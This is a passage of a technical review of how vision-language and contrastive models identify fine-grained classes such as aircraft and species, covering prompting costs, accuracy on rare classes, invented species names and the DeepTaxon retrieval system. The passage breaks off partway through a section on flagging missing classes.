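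InternVL identified at most 69.5% of the aircraft variants, even when trained on full training sets. Qwen2-VL reached 70.0% without training, using examples retrieved from a pool of 1,600 photographs. So the choice of LVLM can matter more than whether it learns from prompts or from weight updates. A linear probe on DINOv3 reached 88.2%, well above both models.

Results on FROW, Pang and colleagues' own benchmark, support the same conclusion. Its open-ended questions require the model to recognise an object and give facts about it, and the score combines both. Training raised InternVL's score on aircraft from 16.8% to 31.8%, but GPT-4o scored 63.8% without this training. InternVL came closer on birds, where training raised its score from 27.7% to 54.7%, compared with 64.2% for GPT-4o.

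A large specialised dataset doesn't guarantee an advantage over a general model either. *MAviS* (Kryklyvets, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an assistant for 1,013 bird species on about 150,000 samples of images and sounds. The assistant's combined score on the paper's benchmark rose from 52.4 to 59.9, while GPT-4o scored 71.2. These scores rate qualities such as clarity and conciseness as well as correctness, so they don't measure how many birds each model identified. GPT-4o also didn't receive the same labelled examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether training or prompting makes better use of them.

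### The cost of 100,000 predictions

In-context learning avoids training but makes every prompt longer. Based on token counts from Jindal and colleagues' tests, a prompt takes 574 tokens with no examples and about 9,600 with 16.

The amount of computation is roughly

operations = 2 × weights × tokens.

For an image encoder, each patch counts as one token, so a 512 × 512 image cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 1,024 tokens. The table uses round, illustrative figures of 100 trillion useful operations per second and $3 per hour for the graphics processor. The estimates leave out the LVLM's vision encoder, its written answer, the search for examples and the time to load the photographs.

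| System | Operations per image | Time for 100,000 images | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, encoder with 86 million weights | 0.18 trillion | 3 minutes | $0.15 |
| Linear probe, encoder with 7 billion weights | 14 trillion | 4 hours | $12 |
| LVLM with 7 billion weights, no examples | 8 trillion | 2.2 hours | $7 |
| LVLM with 7 billion weights, 16 examples | 134 trillion | 37 hours | $112 |

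Under these assumptions, prompting with 16 images takes about 760 times as much computation as the small classifier and about nine times as much as a probe on the very large DINOv3 encoder, which is more accurate on most of the standard datasets.

Users of closed models usually pay by the token. The 16-image prompts would total 960 million tokens and cost $960 at an assumed price of $1 per million, compared with $57 for prompts without examples. Gadetsky and colleagues report that their ImageNet experiment with GPT-4o cost $200 for 5,000 test images with 16 examples per prompt, including the cost of having GPT-4o label the pool. That is four cents per test image, so 100,000 images would cost $4,000 at the same rate.

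Fine-tuning an LVLM can quickly pay for itself if the model then no longer needs examples in its prompts. Gadetsky and colleagues' fine-tuning on images typically took four hours on one processor, or $12 at the assumed rate. Dropping 16 examples from each prompt would save about a tenth of a cent per image, enough to cover the training cost after about 11,000 images. Reinforcement learning takes longer to recover its cost because the model generates several answers for each training image and usually still writes out its reasoning after training.

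For a small job, these differences hardly matter. Classifying 500 photographs with 16 examples each would cost about 56 cents by the table's figures, probably less than the cost of someone's time to set up a training run. Prompting also works with closed models that users can't fine-tune. Adding a new aircraft variant takes only a few labelled photographs in the support pool, and correcting a wrong label takes effect immediately. The model keeps all its general abilities because its weights don't change.

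Most of these advantages are smaller when the alternative is a linear probe. Adding a class means refitting the probe, but with few labels per class this takes a fraction of a second once the encoder has processed the images. A k-NN vote or a cache adapter such as Tip-Adapter can include the new images without fitting. The LVLM is still more flexible, since it can use a written note about where a photograph was taken or answer a question about the aircraft it has identified.

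## How fast does accuracy fall as classes become rarer?

A contrastive model's accuracy is typically about 6 to 10 percentage points lower on a class with a tenth as many training images. The evidence for LVLMs is less direct, but they do badly on species that people seldom photograph. GPT-5 named 10.4% of the birds correctly in a test covering 3,442 species, and GPT-5.2 named 9.5% of the animals correctly in a test on Colombian vertebrates. LVLMs also usually name a species even when the photograph doesn't show enough to identify one.

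### Why a rare class is harder to name

A general model learns what a class looks like mainly from photographs whose captions name it. Ten thousand captioned photographs of an airliner show it from many angles and in many liveries, so the model can learn which features stay the same. If there are only ten, they may all come from one airport, and a contrastive model's vector for the airliner's name may stay close to the vectors for better-known aircraft with similar names.

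A model that writes its answer has a second reason to get rare classes wrong, because it also learns how common each name is. For two classes that look alike, Bayes' rule gives

odds of rare over common, given the photo = (frequency of rare / frequency of common) × (how many times better the photo fits the rare class).

Suppose captions mention one warbler 100 times as often as another, and a photograph fits the rarer bird 20 times better. The odds that it shows the rarer bird are 1/100 × 20, or 1 to 5, so the best guess is still the common one. This is sensible if users' photographs contain the two birds in the same proportions as the captions. But a model that weights its guesses this way will misidentify many of the rarer birds on a test with equal numbers of each species.

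### Counting the training images

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how accuracy depends on the number of training images. They compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including Cars, Aircraft, Flowers, Pets, Food-101 and CUB. For classification datasets, the concepts are the class names. They then counted how often each concept appears in four public training collections, which range from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs:

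1. A text search finds the captions that contain every word of the class name, in any order.
2. An image-tagging model, RAM++, finds the pictures that seem to show the class, using a short description written by GPT-4.
3. The frequency of the class is the number of pairs that both searches find.

Finally, they tested CLIP models trained on these same collections, giving them only the class names. For every model, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency:

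accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f),

where f is the number of matching pairs and b is the gain from ten times as many. Jiang and colleagues fitted a line of the same form to the number of examples in a prompt.

The table shows average accuracy in percent for classes in each frequency range. The last column gives the average difference between neighbouring ranges, excluding classes for which the search found no images. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are a smaller and a larger version of CLIP.

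| Training collection and model | None found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ViT-B/16 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 | 9.1 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 10.5 |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 7.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 6.2 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 | 5.9 |

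For the last model, accuracy averages 76.7% on classes with thousands of images, 67.6% on those with about a tenth as many, and 62.4% on those with about a hundredth. Each further gain takes more images than the last. If a tenfold increase adds six points, a class with 100 images needs 900 more to gain six points and another 9,000 to gain the next six. At that rate, doubling the number of images adds less than two points.

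This relation puts most classes at a disadvantage, because more than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in the training collections. Largely the same concepts were common in each collection, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, so training on a different sample of the web would probably leave the same classes rare.

The counts are rough, especially for aircraft. GPT-4 described the Boeing 707-320 as a mid-size, long-range, narrow-body jet airliner with four engines, which also fits other airliners, so the count may include images of those too. For cars, the text search undercounts because it misses any caption that leaves out a word such as "Sedan". The largest model in the table scored 60.4% on classes for which the search found no images, so either the search missed many images or the model can work out some classes from the words in their names.

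Accuracy may also fall because rare classes are often narrow ones, such as a particular species, with several lookalikes in the same dataset. These classes would be harder to identify even with plenty of training images.

### Later evidence on frequency

Udandarao and colleagues tested an alternative explanation, that common classes score well because the training data contains near-copies of their test images. A model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets was substantially less accurate, but the relation between accuracy and class frequency remained. The relation also held for a model trained only on synthetic images and captions.

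*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) used a better text search and also found a strong correlation between how often a class appears and how accurately it is recognized. A language model listed synonyms for each class, such as "running shoe" and "trainer" for a sneaker, and removed captions that used the words in another sense. The correlation is therefore probably not just an effect of how Udandarao's group counted the names.

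The best evidence that frequency itself matters comes from a study that changed it. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a training method that samples rare concepts more often. On ImageNet, a model trained this way did better on rare classes than a conventionally trained one that had seen twice as many samples, and it lost almost no accuracy on common classes. The test images were the same for both, so the difficulty of the rare classes can't explain the gain.

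*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of CLIP, and of LVLMs built on it, also depends on which concepts appear together in the training data. A model may therefore recognise a familiar bird less reliably in surroundings that the training captions rarely mention with it.

Model size also matters. Udandarao's group collected 130,000 new images for a test called "Let It Wag!", which covers 290 of the rarest concepts in all the training collections, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 75.5% on ImageNet but 45.3% on the rare concepts, even though it had only 290 names to choose from instead of 1,000. The strongest DFN-CLIP model scored 83.4% and 71.9%, so the gap shrank from 30 points to less than 12.

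On this test, a larger network raised accuracy more than extra data did. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 46.6% on the rare concepts when trained on LAION-400M and 51.0% when trained on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large. The gain of 4.4 points is close to the 4.1 predicted from the slope in the table. Keeping LAION-2B and switching to a network about six times as large raised accuracy to 63.5%, almost three times the gain from the extra data. A larger model evidently learns more from the few images there are, so accuracy on rare classes can improve without the exponential increase in data that the paper's title suggests is necessary.

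All of these tests used contrastive models, except for the work on co-occurrence. The training data of current LVLMs is usually secret, so researchers have to estimate frequency from other sources. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) used Google's collection of digitised books, and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognised emotions with common names more accurately than those with rare names, in both English and Chinese. But there are few emotion categories, and people disagree about them. For living things, the number of public photographs is a more useful estimate of frequency.

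### Birds from around the world

The birds in CUB are mostly North American and well photographed. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,442 species, roughly a third of all bird species. Its 31,885 main test photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers upload pictures of wild organisms and identify them together. For each photograph, at least two-thirds of the people who identified the bird agreed on the species.

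The LVLMs received the photograph and a simple question about the bird's species. The contrastive models ranked a list of all the species names. BioCLIP, the predecessor of BioCLIP-2, was trained on a curated collection of images of living things. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | How it answered | Species | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | free naming | 6.7 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5 | free naming | 10.4 | 45.6 |
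| Gemini 2.5 Pro | free naming | 12.7 | 52.8 |
| SigLIP | list | 3.7 | 36.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | list | 7.7 | 48.7 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | list | 11.8 | 56.1 |
| BioCLIP | list | 17.0 | 57.0 |

GPT-5 often recognised the genus but gave the right species in at most 23% of those cases. A random guess among the species in the right genus would be correct about 7% of the time, so GPT-5 could tell related species apart to some extent, but not well. BioCLIP was right in at most 30% of these cases.

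The specialist's lead over Gemini is only 4.3 points, and choosing from a list may account for some of it. Lawrence and colleagues also set GPT-5 and Gemini to their lowest level of reasoning, so both models might do better at a higher one. BioCLIP-2 reached 41% for species and 76% for genus, but its training data contained 56.5% of the test photographs, so its score doesn't measure how well a specialist would do on new ones.

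Rarity explains only part of the accuracy gap between RealBirdID and CUB, where GPT-4o identified 70.5% of the birds from a list. RealBirdID has 17 times as many species, and the LVLMs had no list to choose from. Lawrence and colleagues also made it difficult deliberately, by choosing genera in which volunteers had failed to identify some photographs to the species, such as crows, large gulls and flycatchers. People often photograph crows and gulls, but the species within these groups look very much alike.

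Lawrence and colleagues also tested using location to narrow down the possible species. They shortened the list of candidates with SINR, a model of species ranges that takes a longitude and latitude and returns the probability of finding each species there. With the shorter list, the average of a combined score that rewards answers for being both correct and specific rose from 57.2 to 88.1 out of 100.

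That gain is probably too large to expect in practice. With the shortened lists, the contrastive models always got the genus right, because the lists almost never included species from any other genus. Any place has birds of many genera, so location alone can't have removed all the others. The candidates probably came from the correct genus to begin with, and a user with an unidentified bird wouldn't know its genus.

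### Photographs that nobody can identify

Some photographs don't show enough to identify a bird's species, and the right answer is to say so. Some species can be told apart only by their calls. In other cases, a branch hides the important feature or the image is too blurred. RealBirdID includes 3,253 such photographs. Lawrence and colleagues found them by searching iNaturalist discussions for explanations of why an identification had stopped at the genus, and an expert checked a subset.

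They first tested whether the models were less confident about these photographs. Their measure is the probability that a model is less confident about a randomly chosen unanswerable photograph than about a randomly chosen answerable one. A perfect model would score 100%, and one whose confidence was unrelated to answerability would score 50%. SigLIP scored highest, at 53.2%. The six LVLMs scored between 39% and 46%, so they tended to be slightly more confident about the birds that nobody could identify.

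On the answerable photographs, GPT-5's more confident answers were still more likely to be correct. Averaged over all possible confidence cut-offs, its species accuracy was 21.5%, twice its accuracy on the full set. But the same cut-offs would not filter out the unanswerable photographs.

The researchers also counted how often four open LVLMs declined in words to name a species. The models seldom did so unless the prompt mentioned that option. Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse when unsure raised its average refusal rate on unanswerable photographs from 15% to 67%. This would be a clear improvement only if the model still answered the answerable questions, since a model that always refuses would reach 100%.

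InternVL3's refusal rate depended heavily on small changes in wording, typically varying between 3% and 23% across 15 versions of the same question. Gemma 3 refused only 1% to 2% of the time, whatever the instructions. The reason given for a refusal was usually the quality of the image and almost never the need to hear the bird, even when that was the real reason. In those cases, a sharper photograph would not help the user identify the bird.

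### Colombian vertebrates

Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, tested whether the number of public photographs predicts an LVLM's accuracy. The study used 10,000 iNaturalist photographs, 2,000 each of amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles. All the species occur in Colombia, but the photographs could come from anywhere in their range. For each photograph, GPT-5.2 was told that the animal had been seen in Colombia and had to name its family, genus and species.

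It named the species correctly in 948 cases, or 9.5%. The table gives the accuracy for each group and the results of a statistical model that relates a correct answer to how many public iNaturalist photographs the species has (on a log scale) and the year scientists formally described it. The last two columns show how the odds of a correct answer change when each of these rises by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks effects too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

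| Group | Correct species, % | Odds with more photographs | Odds with a later description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 2.6 | × 1.3* | × 0.8* |
| Birds | 4.5 | × 4.0 | × 0.7* |
| Fishes | 4.0 | × 3.3 | × 0.9* |
| Mammals | 17.2 | × 3.0 | × 0.3 |
| Reptiles | 18.9 | × 1.8 | × 0.3 |

For a mammal with a 10% chance of a correct answer, tripling the odds raises that chance to 25%. Accuracy was higher for species with more photographs in all five groups, though the effect for amphibians could be due to chance. Claude and Gemini models showed similar overall patterns. A species with many photographs on iNaturalist probably has many elsewhere on the web too, so the results don't show that GPT-5.2 trained on iNaturalist.

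These figures can't be converted into the accuracy lost with each tenfold drop in photographs, because the standard deviation differs between groups. Paez Salamanca also gives fitted accuracies for species with few photographs, but they seem to be wrong. Mammals with fewer photographs were harder to identify, yet the fitted accuracy for mammals with few photographs is 41%, more than twice the 17.2% average for all mammals. The statistical model gives more weight to answers that GPT-5.2 called confident and treats repeated photographs of a species as independent. The direction of the effects is therefore more trustworthy than their size.

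Recently described species pose a different problem from rarely photographed ones. Scientists recognised the porcupine *Coendou vossi* as a separate species in 2025, and a general-purpose AI labelled a photograph of it with an older name that public sources still use. Many pictures of the animal may exist under that old name. By contrast, scientists have recognised the armadillo *Cabassous centralis* for decades, but it lives mostly underground, comes out at night and is seldom photographed.

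Outdated names alone should not have lowered the score much. Paez Salamanca matched all names through the Catalogue of Life, a reference list of accepted names and their synonyms, so a plain synonym would normally count as correct. But if taxonomists have split one species into several, the old name is wrong for the new species. Conservationists would also count this as an error, since the new species may be the one that is threatened. Paez Salamanca told Kyoseva (2026), in *New study maps where AI species identification fails*, that mistaking a rare animal for a familiar one could cause people to overlook the rare animal.

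Requiring the model to answer probably didn't reduce the number of correct names. With the option to decline, it would have given fewer wrong answers and perhaps fewer lucky guesses, so its remaining answers might have been more reliable. GPT-5.2 labelled 83.6% of its answers medium-confidence and only 1.5% high-confidence, so accepting only the high-confidence answers would have left nearly all the photographs without a name.

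How the study chose photographs had a larger effect on the results. For each group, the sampling program first picked one of three orders with equal probability. About a third of the reptile photographs should therefore show crocodiles and caimans, which have only a handful of species in Colombia, and another third should show turtles. About a third of the amphibian photographs should show caecilians, which look like worms and live mostly underground. Someone photographing frogs and lizards on a walk would get a very different mix, so the gap between reptiles and amphibians is weak evidence of how well the model would do for that person.

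Some of the wrong answers are surprisingly far off. In a typical fish family, almost 19% of the wrong answers named an animal that wasn't a fish. Kim and Ji found no such errors with GPT-4V, a much older model. GPT-5.2 also did worse on these birds than GPT-5 did on RealBirdID. Poor photographs or mistakes in matching images to labels could be responsible, so the 9.5% may underestimate the model's ability.

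Giving the country in the prompt doesn't stop a model from naming animals that live elsewhere. In the fieldwork that led to the study, a user told an AI model that a photograph of a marsupial came from Colombia, but the model identified the animal as *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a raccoon relative that lives from Mexico to Panama. Automatically checking each answer against a list of Colombian species would have caught the mistake.

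### From the phylum to the species

Rayeed and colleagues' Bio-VQA benchmark shows at which taxonomic levels LVLMs lose accuracy. The table gives the percentage accuracy of its 18 open LVLMs on average, of BioCLIP-2, and of always giving the most common answer. It leaves out MegaDescriptor, the benchmark's other specialist model, which recognises individual animals rather than species.

| Level | Average LVLM | BioCLIP-2 | Commonest answer |
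|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 72.5 | 92.5 | 50.0 |
| Class | 54.5 | 87.4 | 10.0 |
| Order | 54.1 | 82.1 | 11.1 |
| Family | 38.2 | 77.5 | 6.0 |
| Genus | 24.7 | 69.1 | 3.5 |
| Scientific name | 12.3 | 54.4 | under 1 |
| Common name | 3.9 | 50.0 | 1.1 |

The 72.5% at the phylum level is less impressive than it looks, because half the photographs show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates. A model that answered "Chordata" every time would score 50%, and three of the 18 models scored below that. At the class level and below, no single answer would score as well, and the LVLMs fall much further behind the specialist.

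With each step down this table, the classes get rarer, but they also get more numerous and look more alike, so the results can't show how much of the accuracy loss comes from rarity. Yu and colleagues' tests separate rarity from the other two factors slightly better, since LLaVA's accuracy varied widely among bird species at the same level.

Rayeed and colleagues' finding that larger models improve mainly at the broad levels depends partly on how improvement is measured. Going from 8 to 38 billion weights raised InternVL3's accuracy by 18.7 points for the class and 6.5 points for the scientific name. But accuracy for the scientific name started at only 12.4%, so the number of correct scientific names rose by about half, compared with just over a third for the class. A larger network does seem to help with the difficult names, as in the tests of rare concepts with CLIP.

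The largest gap in Bio-VQA is in the common-name questions, where the models answered correctly for 3.9% of the photographs when given no options and 64.5% when given four. Rayeed and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models recognise names they can't recall. This is probably partly true, but two features of the test exaggerate the difference.

The wrong options were random members of the same taxonomic class, so a photograph of a hummingbird could come with an owl, a duck and a penguin as the alternatives. Correcting for guessing lowers the 64.5% accuracy to about 53%. The models gave the scientific name correctly three times as often as the common name. Many species have several common names, so some answers marked wrong may have been names people use.

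### Names of species that don't exist

An LVLM that names species freely can make up a name. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026), in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, measured how often this happens with four small models: Gemma 3 4B and three versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 8 billion weights. Models this small can run on a small computer attached to a camera trap, which may have no internet connection.

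The researchers checked each name against the taxonomy of the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database of species records. Depending on the set of photographs, between 5.9% and 9.6% of the answers were invented names that looked scientific. In the set with 9.6%, 6.3% of the answers combined a real genus with an invented species, and 3.3% had an invented genus. The other 90% or so were real species but the wrong ones, so these percentages appear to cover only the wrong answers.

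Gemma 3 invented names three to eight times as often as any of the Qwen models, and the larger Qwen models did so less often than the smaller ones. Current large models may therefore rarely invent names. Invented names are the easiest errors to catch, because a program can look up every answer in GBIF. This check can't detect wrong answers that name a real species, which were about nine times as common as invented names.

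Zhou and colleagues also tested the models with a list of options, which largely prevents invented names. With 96 species to choose from, the best LVLM, Qwen3-VL 8B, identified 56.5% of the animals in clear iNaturalist photographs. BioCLIP identified 89.7%, although it has only about 300 million weights. Both had the same list, so this comparison is fairer than the one in RealBirdID. BioCLIP's lead most likely comes from its training data, which has far more labelled images of wild species. The LVLMs may also have scored lower because they ran in a compressed form and sometimes failed to pick an option.

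BioCLIP's training did not make it robust to poor photographs. On camera-trap pictures, which are often dark or blurred, its accuracy fell by 18 points to 71.0%, and Qwen3-VL 8B's fell by 22 points to 34.2%. The difference between the two drops is well within the margin of error.

Low accuracy doesn't always mean that a class is rare, as two animals in this study show. The models identified only 3.1% of the mule deer, mostly because they confused them with a close relative. They identified 17.1% of the aardvarks, which look like no other animal, and their wrong answers were spread over many unrelated species. The models roughly recognized the deer but couldn't tell it from its relative, whereas they seem to have barely learned what an aardvark looks like. More captioned photographs should help with the aardvark, but the deer may need photographs that clearly show its distinguishing features.

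### Rare cars and aircraft

The evidence for cars and aircraft is much more limited. Udandarao and colleagues included Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft, but their main results average these with 15 other datasets. The 290 rare concepts in "Let It Wag!" also include some aircraft, but the reported accuracies cover all 290 together. In a related test, three image generators often drew the wrong aircraft when asked for one of these. This suggests that the training data contained few clear examples, but drawing an aircraft is a different task from recognising one.

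The standard datasets are unsuitable for measuring the effect of rarity. FGVC-Aircraft contains only the most photographed variants, and some of these, such as the 737-300, are hard to recognize because they look like other variants. This similarity, rather than how rarely captions name the variants, could also explain why SigLIP is much less accurate on Aircraft than on Cars.

Rarity in the training data can differ greatly from rarity in the world. Britain and France built only 20 Concordes, but the aircraft is famous and has an unmistakable shape, so a general model probably recognizes it more reliably than many ordinary cargo planes. A good test would use the rarer aircraft that Maji and colleagues left out. Researchers could count how often captions name each one, then compare the model's accuracy on it and on a common aircraft that is equally distinctive.

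## Can examples teach a class the model does not know?

Labelled examples can teach an LVLM a new name for something it already recognises. In one test with invented names, the best model named 99% of the photographs correctly. Teaching a model to tell unfamiliar species apart is much harder. With 64 reference photographs in the prompt, an ordinary LVLM identified 25% of wild species, fewer than if it had copied the label of the most similar photograph. After training in how to compare photographs, the same model identified 60%.

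### Three kinds of unfamiliar class

A class can be unfamiliar to a model in three ways:

- Known look, unknown name: the model can tell the thing apart from others but has never met this name for it. The recently reclassified porcupine *Coendou vossi* may be such a case. The examples only have to attach a new word to a familiar appearance.
- Known name, unknown look: the model has read about the class but has seen few or no captioned photographs of it. This may be true of *Cabassous centralis*, the armadillo that people seldom photograph. The examples have to supply the appearance, but what the model has read about size, colour or range can help.
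- Neither known: zoologists described the species after the model's training ended, and it looks unlike anything the model learned to name. All the specific information has to come from the prompt.

Even in the third case, where the model was not trained on images of the new frog, it has learned what frogs look like and which parts of them vary.

### Invented names for familiar things

Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024) tested the first case in *VL-ICL Bench*. Each question uses two classes from MiniImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and animals, under invented names such as "dax" and "perpo". The model sees labelled photographs of both classes and has to name the class of a new photograph, with no list of options. Without examples, every model scores 0%, so prior knowledge of the names can't help.

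The table shows accuracy in percent by number of examples, probably per class. The last column gives each model's best score on the same task with the real names.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 5 examples | Best with real names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 12.7 | 88.0 | 98.7 | 98.3 | – |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5 | 12.0 | 82.5 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4V | 14.0 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 78.0 | 90.0 |
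| IDEFICS-80B | 28.5 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 94.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.5 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 55.2 | 88.3 |

Once the prompt includes both invented names, a model that picks one at random will be right half the time. Qwen-VL-Chat's best score of 58% was therefore not much better than chance, even though it was a large gain from zero. LLaVA-OneVision clearly learned which name belonged to which class.

The very low scores with one example have a different cause. Zong and colleagues found that models often answered with the object's real name, but did so less as the number of examples grew. Repeating the single example also helped Qwen-VL-Chat. The repeated photograph adds no information about the object's appearance, so part of the difficulty must be getting the model to adopt the new name. A model could similarly keep using the old name for a reclassified species.

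These tests are far easier than fine-grained recognition because the two classes usually look nothing alike. They also don't show what happens with more than two classes. In the three-class test by de Senneville and colleagues, one example per class was not enough for a small LVLM.

*UniICL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related task, in which the prompt attaches new words to unusual concepts in computer-generated pictures. The task is meant to include concepts that the models have never seen, which would bring it closer to the third case, but an image generator probably builds such concepts from familiar parts.

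Without examples, the models scored between 20% and 24%. With up to eight examples in the prompt, Qwen3-VL 8B reached 66% and Qwen3-VL 32B reached 63%, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 questions. Two versions of the older Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 and 32 billion weights, both peaked at 38%, and InternVL3.5 38B peaked at 27%. Model generation mattered much more than size in this test.

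Training can also improve a model's ability to learn from examples. Xu and colleagues trained BAGEL, a model that both reads and generates images, on about 767,000 prompts with examples, including 50,000 that introduced new words. Its best score rose from 41% to 70% on the new-word task and from 72.0% to 83.5% on the invented names of VL-ICL Bench. They also added a small module to help the model use its examples, but the training data accounted for most of the improvement across their understanding tasks.

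### Written rules in place of photographs

If a model knows a class only by name, text might make up for the missing pictures. Jindal and colleagues replaced example photographs with rules that the LVLM had written about them. Their experiments offer an indirect test of this idea, although they used familiar classes. The table compares the results for five photographs and five sets of rules, in percent.

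| Model and dataset | No examples | 5 photographs | 5 sets of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Aircraft | 28.3 | 59.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Aircraft | 7.9 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Flowers | 24.1 | 94.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Flowers | 10.7 | 90.5 | 87.2 |

Photographs work better in all four cases, and adding more rules doesn't close the gap. With 25 sets, Qwen2.5-VL reached 56.3% on Aircraft and stayed at 87.5% on Flowers, while Gemma fell to 82.0% on Flowers. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the shape of a petal or the proportions of a fuselage are easy to see but hard to put into words.

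The rules' one clear advantage is that they are shorter. A set takes about 95 tokens, compared with about 550 for a photograph, and with five examples the model answered more than three times as fast.

A control experiment shows why this method would probably work poorly for unknown classes. Gemma wrote a second collection of rules from the class names alone. With five sets of these rules, it identified 34.1% of the aircraft, so about 94% of the gain over no examples didn't depend on what the training photographs showed. That part of the gain came from the retrieved names and Gemma's existing knowledge of them. Without such knowledge of an aircraft, Gemma would have had to write the rules from the photographs.

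The model can't describe visual details more accurately than it perceives them, and some of the published rules are wrong even for common flowers. One rule separates sweet william from dianthus by petal count, giving six for sweet william and five for dianthus, but sweet william is a dianthus and normally has five. For an unfamiliar species, rules from the specialist who described it would be safer.

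### Learning to compare photographs

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTaxon*, built a system that identifies species by comparing a query with labelled reference photographs. It works as follows:

1. A contrastive model's image encoder ranks 400,000 labelled iNaturalist photographs by their similarity to the query. They cover 10,000 species, with about 40 photographs each.
2. The system goes down this ranking until it has 16 different species, and keeps the four most similar photographs of each.
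3. Qwen2.5-VL 7B receives the query, the 64 reference photographs and their species names, and writes out a comparison.
4. It ends with one of the 16 names or the word "Discovery", which means that none of them fits.

Collecting species instead of single photographs matters for rare classes. Otherwise, a common species with many similar pictures could fill the whole prompt.

Qwen2.5-VL was trained to make the comparison in the third step. A larger LVLM wrote comparisons for queries whose species were known, and Wang and colleagues kept the 76,621 that ended with the right decision. The right decision was the species name if that species was among the candidates and "Discovery" if it wasn't, so nobody had to label the missing species separately. Qwen2.5-VL first learned to imitate these comparisons. It was then trained on 10,500 harder cases with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that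 Visual-RFT also uses.

The next table shows accuracy on 10,000 test photographs, one per species, with four reference photographs for each candidate. All figures are percentages.

| Candidate species | Right species among them | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.4 | 28.6 | 49.6 |
| 8 | 70.2 | 28.3 | 55.7 |
| 16 | 79.8 | 24.9 | 60.1 |
| 32 | 86.5 | 21.6 | 61.6 |

Copying the label of the single most similar photograph would give 34.6% accuracy. Before training, the model did worse than that with any number of candidates, and it got worse as the list grew, even though the right species was on the list more often. With 16 candidates, going from one photograph per species to four lowered the model's accuracy from 28.3% to 24.9% before training, but raised it from 52.7% to 60.1% after training.

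When the list of 16 candidates included the right species, the trained model picked it about 75% of the time. That is far below the 89.8% that a linear probe on DINOv3 reached on iNaturalist 2021, although the probe learned from far more labelled photographs.

The iNaturalist result is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar species, because the training comparisons came from the same 10,000 species. A better test is to replace the reference photographs with those from another dataset without changing the model. The table shows the results in percent. The first column gives results for Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a much larger LVLM, without any reference photographs.

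| Dataset | 72B model, no references | 7B model with references, before training | Label of the nearest photograph | DeepTaxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4.2 | 27.6 | 58.6 | 67.4 |
| Cars | 3.5 | 83.6 | 89.8 | 93.0 |
| Flowers | 48.4 | 40.6 | 97.2 | 99.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | 17.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 84.1 |
| Butterfly-200 | 20.1 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 80.4 |
| Food-101 | 49.6 | 28.9 | 91.0 | 90.0 |

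Butterfly-200 comes closest to a test of unknown classes, since 130 of its 200 categories are missing from the iNaturalist references. DeepTaxon scores 15 points higher there than copying the label of the nearest photograph. It must have learned something general about comparing butterflies, although some of these species may have been in Qwen2.5-VL's original training data. On Food-101, comparing examples doesn't help.

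The first two columns make ordinary LVLMs look weaker than they are. In tests by Jindal and colleagues, the small Qwen2.5-VL without examples scored much higher on Aircraft than the larger model's 4.2%, which probably reflects stricter scoring. With ten retrieved photographs and no training, the small model came within about five points of DeepTaxon on Aircraft and three on Flowers.

The difference may lie in the prompt. DeepTaxon's prompt contains many more photographs and lets the model reject all the candidates. In both examples that Wang and colleagues describe, the model rejected the right species before training. In one, it rejected a white-plumed honeyeater on a wire, and its stated reason was that similar birds are usually found in trees. Training clearly fixed a serious weakness in how the model handled this prompt, but a simpler prompt might have avoided much of the problem.

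DeepTaxon therefore combines training with in-context learning. Its developers trained the model once to compare images. A user can then add a species by supplying labelled photographs, with no further training.

### Noticing that a class is missing

A system that can only choose from its references will mislabel every new species as one it already has. DeepTaxon's "Discovery" answer is meant to prevent this. Wang and colleagues tested it with photographs of classes missing from the iNaturalist references. Most of these classes are well known to science and new only to the system.

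They compared it with a trained classifier that rejects low-probability answers, and chose the threshold so that accuracy on known species dropped by at most 5% of its original value. The table shows the percentage of missing classes that each method flagged.

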